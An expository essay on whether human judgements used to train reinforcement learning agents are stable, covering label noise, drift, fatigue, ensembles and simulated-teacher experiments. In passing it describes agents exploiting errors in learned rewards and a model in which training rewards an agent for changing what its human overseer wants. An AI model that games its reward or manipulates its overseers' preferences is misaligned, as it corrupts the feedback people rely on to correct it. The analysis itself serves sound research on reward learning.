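# The stability of human judgements of environment states in learning from human feedback

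## What it means to treat a judgement of a state as stable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. In the standard notation, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the agent maximises the expected value of

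$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Writing $R$ is easy for a game with a score, but very hard for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, and a badly written $R$ rewards the wrong behaviour. One way round this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge what the agent has done and researchers fit a model to their judgements. This model, the learned reward function, then supplies the numbers that $R$ would have supplied. The model is needed because people don't have time to judge everything the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of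 the agents' interactions.

A small number of human judgements guides everything the agent does. If those judgements had differed because someone else made them, or because the same person made them on another day, the agent would have learned something else. A judgement is stable when it depends only on the state being judged. Most training methods assume, usually implicitly, that judgements are stable.

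A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. The operator, a person whose judgements train the agent, sees only a partial observation of it, often one image or a short clip. For example, a camera above a table shows a mug but not the crack on its far side. If a cracked mug and an intact one produce the same image, the operator will judge them alike, and the error comes from the camera's limited view rather than the operator's judgement.

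### Labels, ratings and comparisons

The simplest question is whether a state is good or bad. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) asked this about screens from two Atari games. They chose the format because people find it easier to call a state good or bad than to give it a number. *ARM* (2026), a project on robot manipulation, also used simple categories. Its five annotators chose between +1, 0 and −1 and labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark the exact boundaries between subtasks.

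For a rating, a person instead gives a number, say from 1 to 5. TAMER, an early system by Knox and Stone, took numerical signals from a human trainer and chose the actions with the highest predicted human reward. Ratings carry more information than a yes or no, but people need a shared idea of what a 4 means. Kaufmann and colleagues note that judgements of one item in isolation have no fixed reference point, so the operator has to keep them consistent.

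A comparison supplies the reference point. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds. To turn the answers into rewards, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total learned rewards over clips 1 and 2, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

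$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference $R_1-R_2$, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This protects comparisons from differences in overall harshness. An operator who is equally harsh on everything gives the same comparisons as a lenient one, although their labels and ratings would be quite different. It does not protect them from changes in what the operator values. If an operator starts to care more about speed and less about smooth movement, the difference in reward between two clips changes, and so does the choice.

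### The assumption, written out

Write $y$ for the operator's answer about state $s$. The training method treats the answer as a function of the state alone:

$$y = h(s)$$

With a real person in front of the screen, something closer to this happens:

$$y = h(s;\ \text{operator},\ \text{time},\ \text{condition})$$

"Condition" stands for anything about the situation of judging that is not part of the state, such as the hour of the day, the time already worked, the screen, or the item that came just before. The invariance assumption is the claim that the extra arguments make no difference:

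$$h(s;\ \text{operator},\ \text{time},\ \text{condition}) = h(s) \quad \text{for every operator, time and condition}$$

If one allows for random slips, the equality applies to the probability of each answer instead of to every single answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) formalised the same gap for comparisons in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their model, people answer according to a utility $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the thing they judge and $z$ is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answer but is not an input to the learned model. Their examples of $z$ include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and noise. The trained model, $\hat{u}(a)$, does not include $z$, so it has to combine answers across contexts. They proved that it does so by a voting rule, the Borda count, which can give a different ranking from average utility.

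The invariance assumption packs three claims into one equation, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Treating a judgement of a state as stable means assuming, first, that any annotator would give the same judgement. But two operators might look at the same frame of a skiing game under the same conditions and disagree, one calling it bad because the skier has missed a gate and the other calling it good because the skier is fast. Liu and colleagues observe that the Bradley–Terry model "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that every annotator has the same preferences, while real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

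Treating a judgement as stable also assumes that it doesn't change over time. An operator who sees the same frame under the same conditions in March and in June should judge it the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model without this assumption. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward function, but in this model the person's reward function has a parameter $\theta$ that changes along with the state at each step, according to a transition rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$. The rule includes the agent's action $a_t$, so the agent can affect what the person will later want. This is a worse problem than change alone, because training may then reward the agent for changing the person.

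The remaining claim is that the judgement doesn't depend on the conditions under which it is made. The same operator, in the same week, may see a mediocre frame after ten terrible ones, or in the seventh hour of a shift. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "feedback state" for the circumstances behind a judgement, including the person's knowledge and exhaustion, the interface, and the agent. The hour of the day counts as a condition because it recurs, whereas time as discussed in the previous paragraph only runs forward. If operators label in the mornings early in a project and at night later on, nobody can tell afterwards whether the hour or the passage of time affected their labels.

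Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, made nearly the same division when they argued that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. They also criticized most human models in reinforcement learning as static. Their position paper lists research questions but reports no measurements. It therefore supports the claim that the assumption of stability is widespread and unrealistic in principle, but it cannot be used to estimate how inaccurate the assumption is in a particular project.

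### Different histories behind the same labels

Suppose one frame of a bowling game receives a hundred labels, sixty "good" and forty "bad". That split could have very different causes.

The innocent explanation is random error. One operator finds the frame hard to call and answers "good" six times in ten, whatever the day. Many models of human feedback allow for this and for little else. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference for any clip at 95%. The Advise method, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, has a single consistency level $C$, the probability that the trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct. Liu and colleagues review a refinement in which each annotator has a personal reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference:

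$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}$$

An annotator with $\beta$ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a large $\beta$ follows the reward closely. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, every annotator in this model ranks the clips in the same order. The model therefore allows for annotators who are careless but not for annotators who want different things. Independent random error is the easiest kind of variation to handle, since more labels average it out.

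Collecting more labels does not remove a constant bias. Perhaps only forty of the hundred should have been "good", and the operator has a lenient criterion, meaning that they readily say "good". Another ten thousand labels from the same operator would give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described bias as the average error in judgements, while Olivier Sibony defined noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. By those definitions, a biased operator can be perfectly stable. The invariance assumption then holds even though the labels are wrong, so evidence that judgements are stable does not show that they are correct.

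With drift, the operator's standard rose over time, so they said "good" the first sixty times and "bad" the last forty. Sorting the labels by date makes this change obvious, but without the dates the labels are indistinguishable from coin flips.

Or there may have been a hundred operators who really disagree, with sixty liking the frame, forty not liking it, and all of them ready to give the same answer next month. Sibony's example of noise is different, because when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. The same is true when people disagree about whether the robot broke the glass, but not when they disagree about whether the cushions are in a nice place. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates real disagreement from rater error in its model of text ratings. The model gives each rater a stable set of responses and adds error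 as a separate layer.

There is no general answer to how much of each kind of variation to expect, but *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives a breakdown for one small task, in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for sentences. Of the variance from random factors, 29.1% came from who the annotator was, 22.9% from annotators reacting differently to particular items, and 32.6% was residual noise. Item difficulty accounted for only 7.3%. The first figure roughly corresponds to a difference in level between people, and the second to disagreement about particular items. A study of three people rating emojis is weak evidence about judgements of camera images, and none of these figures isolates change over time. Still, it would have been badly wrong to treat all the variation in this task as random error.

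### FRESH, a system built on good and bad labels

By 2020, deep reinforcement learning had beaten expert human players at many Atari games. Bowling and Skiing were exceptions because their rewards come late. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins arrive at the end of the next turn. In Skiing, the agent learns how many gates it passed only when the game is over. Xiao and colleagues built FRESH (feedback-based reward shaping) to provide feedback from human judgements during these delays.

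An operator watched recorded play and marked actions and states as good or bad, answered "not sure", or skipped the rest of a recording. The operator judged an action as a single choice and a state by the prospects of the whole position. The "states" were stacks of four consecutive grey-scale frames, so they were strictly observations. The researchers began with 100 games of random play and collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, then asked for more every 30 games as the agent trained. The operator gave roughly one "good" label for every five "bad".

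A neural network $g(s)$ learned to predict the probability that a state is good. Its loss on a single label depended on which of the two answers the operator had given:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log g(s) & \text{for a good label} \\ -\log\,[\,1-g(s)\,] & \text{for a bad label} \end{cases}$$

which is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. For the bowling frame with sixty "good" labels out of a hundred, the average loss is $-0.6\log g - 0.4\log(1-g)$, and its minimum is at $g = 0.6$. That holds whether the sixty came from a wavering operator, a lenient one, a changing one or a divided crowd.

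The network had ten output branches, or heads, for states and ten more for actions, on top of shared layers. Each head trained on its own random subset of the labels. When the average of the ten state heads was above 0.5, the system predicted "good". It paid a bonus only if the heads also agreed closely, with a standard deviation below 0.02, a threshold that about 85% of the outputs passed. The total reward was

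$$r = r_e + 0.2\,r_a + 0.1\,r_s$$

where $r_e$ is the game's own reward, and $r_a$ and $r_s$ are bonuses of 1 or 0 for a well-judged action and a good new state.

The method worked well by the standards of the time. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, while a standard method (Double DQN) had reached 70.5. In Skiing it averaged −4,400, level with the expert. However, these scores are weak evidence that the judgements of states were good. When Xiao and colleagues trained the Bowling agent with action labels only, it did slightly worse than with both kinds. With state labels only, it failed to get a high score. They concluded that state labels alone do not guide learning efficiently in this game, which is plausible, since a label on a position does not indicate which button to press. Unstable labels could also have contributed to the failure, but the experiment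 could not separate the two explanations. The agent also received the game's own reward throughout, which could have corrected a misleading bonus.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden human function $h_s$ can vary over time, and that operators may change what they expect of the agent as training goes on, but nothing in their method accounts for these changes. Each entry in the feedback buffer consists of a state, a label and a mask that assigns the label to certain heads. The entry doesn't record the date or the operator, and $g(s)$ takes neither as an input. At every update, the network trains on all the labels in the buffer, old and new.

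After an hour of random play, an operator might well label a frame good if it shows the ball about to clip two pins. Some hundreds of games later, when the agent often clears the lane, the same operator might label that frame bad. Both labels go into the buffer as statements about the same frame, and $g$ settles somewhere between them. Feedback that depends on how well the agent is currently doing is called policy-dependent feedback, and a method called COACH takes it into account, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

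Other conditions also went unrecorded. The researchers gave priority to the random games with the highest scores, so the order of viewing was far from neutral, and they note that playback can be much slower than real play. They also removed the game score from the frames given to the network, but do not say whether they removed it from the operator's display. If the operators could see the score, their labels may have depended on information the network never received. The paper does not give the number of operators. Each curve in its main results averages five runs "with different human feedback", which could have come from one person or five.

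Christiano and colleagues also treated human judgements as stable, so FRESH is not unusual in this. Each entry in their database recorded two clips and the choice between them, but not who chose or when. They picked learning algorithms that cope with a changing reward because they kept refitting their own estimate of it, not because they expected the person's judgements to change.

### Why agreement within an ensemble is no safeguard

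The ten heads may agree even when the labels are unreliable, in which case the threshold would not block the bonus.

The heads would disagree if there were too few labels. In an idealised case, each head estimates how often one kind of state is good by counting labels resampled at random from the buffer. Suppose that a careful operator would call these states good 30% of the time, but all the labels come from a lenient period when the operator called them good 70% of the time. Each head's estimate is then near 0.7, with a spread of about $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$ for $n$ labels. At 525 labels the spread is 0.02, and with more labels than that the system gives the bonus on every visit to these states, although most of them do not deserve it. The extra labels make the heads agree more closely but do not make their estimates more accurate. The heads also agree if the operator's judgements drift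 while the buffer fills, because each head draws on early and late labels in about the same proportions and so converges on the same blend.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out the general version. They studied language models and reward models that score text, but the algebra does not depend on what is being scored. Let the error of member $j$ in an ensemble of $J$ members be $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_j$ is the member's own, independent of the rest. Then

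$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the error of the ensemble's average and $D$ is the disagreement among its members. The shared error $c$ appears on the left and is absent on the right. With ten members, $\operatorname{Var}(u_j)=1$ and no shared error, the average has an error variance of 0.1 and the expected disagreement is 0.9. Now set $\operatorname{Var}(c)=4$. The error variance jumps to 4.1 and the disagreement is still 0.9.

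A more sophisticated statistic would not help either. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores stay exactly the same if one adds any pattern of values that averages to zero to the true quality and subtracts that pattern from every member's error. The data are therefore identical whether the members are right or share a mistake, and telling these cases apart requires an outside anchor or a further assumption.

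Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models for text reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. In their better ensembles, each member had a different random seed from pretraining onwards. The heads in FRESH were far less independent than these members, since they shared most of a network as well as a buffer.

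Ensemble disagreement is also a common way to choose which items people should judge next. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which their ensemble's predictions varied most, and found that this hurt performance in some tasks. If a shift is common to all the labels, the heads agree on the affected states, so the rule is unlikely to select those states for another judgement. A second judgement of the same state, from another operator or on another day, could reveal the shift, but only if someone had recorded who gave each label and when, and the FRESH buffer has no field for either.

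## What unstable judgements do to the learned reward function

A learned reward function reproduces the average of the labels it was trained on. If an operator's judgements of a state vary, the average for that state shifts, and the effect on the agent depends on how the averages for other states change. Some kinds of instability preserve the ranking of states, but others place a worse state above a better one, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

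### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose that a careful operator would call a state good with probability $g$, and that slips of the hand reverse a fraction $e$ of all answers, whatever the state. A "good" label then has two possible origins. Either the operator meant "good" and did not slip, or the operator meant "bad" and did:

$$g' = g(1-e) + (1-g)e = (1-2e)\,g + e$$

With $e = 0.2$, a state with $g = 0.90$ has $g' = 0.74$, and a state with $g = 0.10$ has $g' = 0.26$. Values move towards 0.5, but as long as $e$ is below 0.5, $g'$ rises with $g$ and the states keep their order. A value of exactly 0.5 doesn't change, so a system like FRESH, which gives a bonus when the predicted probability is above 0.5, would still reward the same states if it had enough labels. When $e$ is 0.5 the labels are random, and above that the order of the states reverses.

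Comparisons behave the same way. If people prefer one clip to another 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at $\ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$. If 20% of the answers flip, the preference drops to 74% and the difference drops by about half, to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, but the same clip still has the higher reward.

Random flips make labels less informative. If each label is flipped with probability $e$, the expected difference between two states' average labels is multiplied by $1-2e$, while the sampling error of each average stays the same or grows. Telling the states apart therefore takes at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times at a 10% error rate, 4 times at 25%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

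Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones, which matters because an agent adds rewards up. Suppose a crash is 5 points worse than an uneventful clip and a small success is 1 point better. One crash and three successes total −2, so the agent should do nothing instead. If operators compare each kind of clip with an uneventful one and 20% of the answers flip, the learned penalty for a crash is 1.36 and the learned reward for a success is 0.57. The same plan now totals +0.35, so the agent chooses it and crashes, even though the learned reward function still ranks single clips correctly.

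Real operators seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let $t$ be the probability that a state which deserves "good" gets that label, and $f$ the probability that a state which deserves "bad" gets it anyway. Then

$$g' = f + (t-f)\,g$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the effect of training a language model on unreliable pass-or-fail marks depends on the sign of $J = t - f$, where $t$ is the probability that a good answer is marked as a pass and $f$ is the probability that a bad answer is. If $J$ is positive, training increases the share of good answers. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. When good and bad answers have the same probability $e$ of being mismarked, $J = 1-2e$.

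A lenient operator with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ has $J = 0.5$, so the ranking of states doesn't change. But a state that should score 0.30 now scores 0.55, which is above FRESH's threshold. Constant leniency therefore harms a method with a fixed cut-off but not one that uses only the order of states.

### The 10% allowance for error

Anyone who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Christiano and colleagues corrected for it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so $e = 0.05$. They reasoned that people have "a constant probability of making an error", even when the right answer is obvious. If the true rate is 5%, the fitted gaps return to full size and the crash penalty is 5 points again.

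Treating the error rate as constant is a stability assumption, because the same 5% has to hold for every contractor, in the first minute and the fifth hour, and for both sharp and blurred clips. If the true rate is 20% everywhere, the correction turns the recorded 74% into a gap of 1.19, which is well short of 2.20 but has the correct sign. The problem is more serious when the rate is 5% for some clips and 20% for others, because no single correction fits both.

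### Errors that are commoner for some states

For example, a robot clearing a table might encounter three states, A, B and C. A's reward is 2.20 higher than B's, and C's is 1.50 higher than B's, so A's should be 0.70 higher than C's. Operators compare A with B and C with B, but never A with C. A's image has glare on it, and operators reverse 20% of the comparisons that include it. The images of B and C are clear, and operators compare those two without error.

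The learned gaps are 1.05 for A over B and 1.50 for C over B. C now ranks above A, so the agent will work towards the wrong state.

Operators still chose A over B 74% of the time, so both pairs came out in the right order. The mistake appears only when the model links A to C through B. More labels on the same two pairs would only make the estimates of 1.05 and 1.50 more precise. The 5% allowance makes the error slightly larger, since it raises A's gap to 1.19 and C's to 1.76. Comparing A with C directly would help. Even with the flips, operators would choose A over C 60% of the time, and if all three pairs came up equally often, the fitted model would rank A first.

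*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) generalises this problem by writing the probability of a flipped preference label as a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ of the two clips. The errors are uniform if $N$ is constant and "feature-dependent" if it varies with what the clips show. The paper's examples of feature-dependent errors include mistakes on clips that look almost alike and mistakes made because a football is so hard to see that the judge misses it.

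### A condition tied to the state

In the next example, operators always give the label they intend. States A and B are equally good. A fresh operator calls either state good 70% of the time, and a tired operator, who is harsher, does so 40% of the time. These figures are illustrative; real fatigue effects may be smaller or run the other way. A happens to come up early in the shift, so fresh operators give 80% of its labels but only 20% of B's.

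$$\text{A: } 0.8\times0.70 + 0.2\times0.40 = 0.64 \qquad \text{B: } 0.2\times0.70 + 0.8\times0.40 = 0.46$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent gets a bonus for A and nothing for B. The reward now includes the operator's fatigue as though it were a property of the table. This can happen whenever a queue is sorted by game, score or date. It can also happen without sorting, because an improving agent reaches its best states late in the project, when the operator's standards may have changed.

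Collecting more labels makes the mistake more likely. With 100 labels per state, the standard error of B's average is about 0.05, so the average still has roughly a one in five chance of landing above the threshold. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.005 and the chance is practically zero.

Random assignment works because it breaks the link between state and condition. If a coin decides whether each label comes from a fresh or a tired period, both states average 0.55 and both earn the bonus. Some imbalance will remain by chance. With 100 labels, the share of fresh ones will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which moves the average by 0.015, but this error does shrink with more labels. Randomising does not establish whether the fresh or the tired operator is the better judge, however. If only a fifth of all labelling hours are fresh, both states average 0.46 and neither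 earns the bonus.

Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't depend on how harsh the operator is overall. But a tired operator who stops noticing small scratches will still misjudge pairs in which scratches matter.

### How wrong the model of the operator can be

Every training method contains a model of the person who gives the feedback, and the invariance assumption is part of that model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a wrong model distorts the learned reward. They used demonstrations, in which the person performs the task instead of judging it, so their results apply to labels only by analogy.

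Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and who would probably have produced exactly that data. Yet this person's true reward is far from the inferred one. The person's behaviour differs from the model only at the precise actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it does look contrived.

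The second theorem gives a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again later. Under this condition a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward.

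Experimental results were consistent with the bound. In one experiment, ten people flew a simulated lunar lander, and many crashed because they did not allow for gravity. Hong and colleagues first assumed a near-perfect pilot, and the reward estimate improved steadily as they made the assumed pilot more like the participants.

However, the bound applies only to the reward parameters. Hong and colleagues could not bound the agent's performance because some environments amplify small errors in the reward. A threshold also amplifies errors. In the fatigue example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the operators and a stable operator who calls each state good 55% of the time is only about 0.017, but that difference decides which state gets the bonus.

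*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, separates the harm done by irrational behaviour from the harm done by modelling it wrongly. In random decision problems and a driving task, a learner given the correct model of the person's irrationality could infer the reward reasonably well, and sometimes better than from a rational person. A learner that modelled everyone as noisily rational did much worse. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward and never sees a larger one further off. Because the learner assumes the person saw both, it infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

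If the same holds for labels, an operator who gets harsher with fatigue is manageable as long as the training data include when the operator was tired. A model can then fit 0.70 and 0.40 separately and infer that A and B are equal.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

A person's true reward function is unknown, so researchers who want to measure the damage from errors usually replace the person with a simulated teacher. This program judges according to a known reward function and makes the kinds of mistakes that researchers choose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of simulated teachers.

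Their program skips a pair of clips if neither earns enough reward, and answers "equal" if the totals are close. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula and reverses it with probability $\epsilon$. Changing one setting at a time produces six teachers. "Oracle" is always right, "Mistake" reverses 10% of its answers, and "Stoc" chooses by the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs. "Myopic" gives more weight to the end of a clip. "Skip" can skip low-reward pairs, and "Equal" can answer "equal" when the totals are close.

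Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Agents learned fairly well from the simulated teachers Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walker, agents learned even better from Skip and Equal than from Oracle. This is a good reason to let operators decline to choose when two options are close.

They also tried to repair the Mistake labels by softening each one from 1 to 0.95 or from 0 to 0.05, but gained very little. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that 10% of answers are random, but the two methods shift the fitted preference in opposite directions. If 74% of answers favour a clip, softening the labels lowers the fitted preference to 71.6%, while allowing for 10% random answers raises it to 76.7%. The small gain from softening is therefore weak evidence against allowing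 for random answers.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong et al., 2024) tested the Mistake teacher at higher error rates on tasks including the two-legged Walker, where returns can reach 1,000. With PEBBLE, a standard method that has no defence against errors, the average return on Walker was 877 with perfect answers, 749 with 10% of answers reversed, and 431 with 30% reversed, even though the last case used twice as many labels.

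RIME, the paper's own method, drops labels that conflict too strongly with the current reward function. It reverses a label if the function gave the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand. The table shows RIME's results with a fixed number of labels and, at the 30% rate, with more labels. The first two rows are returns and the last two are success rates in per cent.

| Task (labels) | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 30% errors, more labels |
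|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 (1,000 labels) |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 (4,000 labels) |
| Button Press (10,000) | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 (20,000 labels) |
| Hammer (20,000) | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 58.5 (80,000 labels) |

This is close to what the derivation predicts for uniform flips. By the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule, compensating for a rise in errors from 10% to 30% takes about four times as many labels. Doubling the labels recovered much of the loss. On Hammer, the one task with four times as many, the success rate was back above its level with 10% errors. But the standard deviations between Hammer runs were above 40 points, so the match may be partly luck.

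Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on most of their Atari games were often about as useful as 40% fewer labels from an error-free program. By the same rule, if random flips caused the whole shortfall, the flip rate was at most about 11%. Human labels did worse in the game Montezuma's Revenge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that training on this game succeeded with labels computed from the game's score but failed with human ones, partly because the game was sensitive to label errors.

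*The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Páez Franco reversed 0, 25, 40, 50, 75 or 100% of simulated preferences on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. With 25% reversed, performance fell significantly in every case except the pendulum task with queries chosen where the reward models disagreed most. On the landing task, as reversals increased from zero, the average return fell from −989 to about −30,000 with queries chosen by disagreement, and from −2,210 to about −18,000 with random queries.

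Páez Franco presents this as a study of people who disagree with one another. But the program reversed each answer independently, so the labels look the same whether a quarter of the answers are mistakes or a quarter of the people want the opposite. The experiments also used a limited number of queries and averaged only three runs per setting. With 25% errors, an agent needs at least four times as many labels as it would without errors, so the results may reflect a shortage of labels rather than a limit of the method.

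### Why the error rate alone says little

Li and colleagues kept the share of errors fixed and changed where the errors fell. They used RIME throughout, and these are the average returns with 30% of the labels wrong:

| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On pairs with nearly equal learned reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
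| On pairs that are both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Standard deviations over five runs range from 83 to 228, so most of these differences are uncertain, but the fall from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is large enough to take seriously. In that condition, the program reversed every answer about the pairs for which the reward function's predictions were least certain. The overall error rate was 30%, but it was 100% for those pairs, so the labels consistently trained the function towards the wrong order on them.

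At the 10% rate, targeted errors gave lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error pattern. All four exceptions were on Walker.

Unstable judgements are sometimes nearly harmless. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the teacher for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model compared pairs of images and got 45.8% of them wrong, yet the agent's return was −201, against −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's errors were on images that looked almost the same, where a wrong answer does little harm. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each in this test.

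Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. If every answer had been equally likely to be wrong, 100 labels should have been far too few, but the robot trained with their method, RIME, learned to do several backflips in a row. Perhaps the students erred mostly on pairs that were close in quality. They may also have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts, in which case many of the answers counted as wrong were not mistakes.

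Filtering does not always solve the problem. On HalfCheetah, RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cases Li and colleagues tested, and methods without a filter often beat it. A filter that relies on the current reward function can also discard the better labels. If most labels come from tired operators, the few from fresh operators will look like outliers.

Errors do much less damage when judgements are plentiful. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a language model to write code with a checker that wrongly failed some solutions and wrongly passed others. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%. The checker's random errors probably average out because it marks every attempt, while operators judge a few hundred or a few thousand clips. With both rates at 50%, the best score was still 0.781, but $J$ is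 then zero and the marks carry no information, so this score probably reflects what the model could already do.

These experiments tested random slips and errors that depended on what the clips showed. None of them made the error rate depend on the hour, the operator or the previous item. The fatigue example is supported by arithmetic but not by a comparable experiment.

### How a policy finds the wrong rewards

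So far we have considered errors spread over whatever states the operators happened to see. A trained policy visits states unevenly, because it goes where the learned reward is highest.

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally good states, and the learned rewards have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The state with the highest learned reward will be the one with the largest positive error, about +0.32. With more states, this error would be larger.

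Large reward errors on a few states do more harm than average accuracy suggests. If the learned reward is right for 990 states and far too high for 10, it will appear 99% accurate when tested on randomly chosen states, but the agent may spend nearly all its time in those 10.

High accuracy on held-out labels does not guarantee a good reward function. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward functions that rely on features which merely accompany good behaviour. In one set of tests, they used 52,326 comparisons and gave the reward function every feature on which the preferences depended. It predicted held-out comparisons well, but the agents trained on it earned very little true reward. The learned function consistently scored these agents above agents trained on the true reward. A link between labellers'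 fatigue and the states they judge would supply this kind of misleading feature, and held-out labels with the same link would not expose it.

Christiano and colleagues saw a milder case in the game Pong. When they collected all the labels before training and never updated the reward function, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains. New labels then cover the states the agent has begun to exploit.

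That remedy works better for rewards that are too high than for rewards that are too low. In the fatigue example, the agent heads for A, so operators keep seeing A. If the new labels come from a fair mix of fresh and tired hours, A's average settles at its correct value of 0.55. B stays at 0.46 because the agent no longer goes there, so nobody is asked to judge it.

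## Testing whether judgements are stable

The only way to find out whether operators' judgements are stable is to ask some questions more than once. In a full test, operators judge some states twice, and several operators judge some of the same states. The software shows the states in random order and records who judged what and when.

### Repeats, shared states, random order and records

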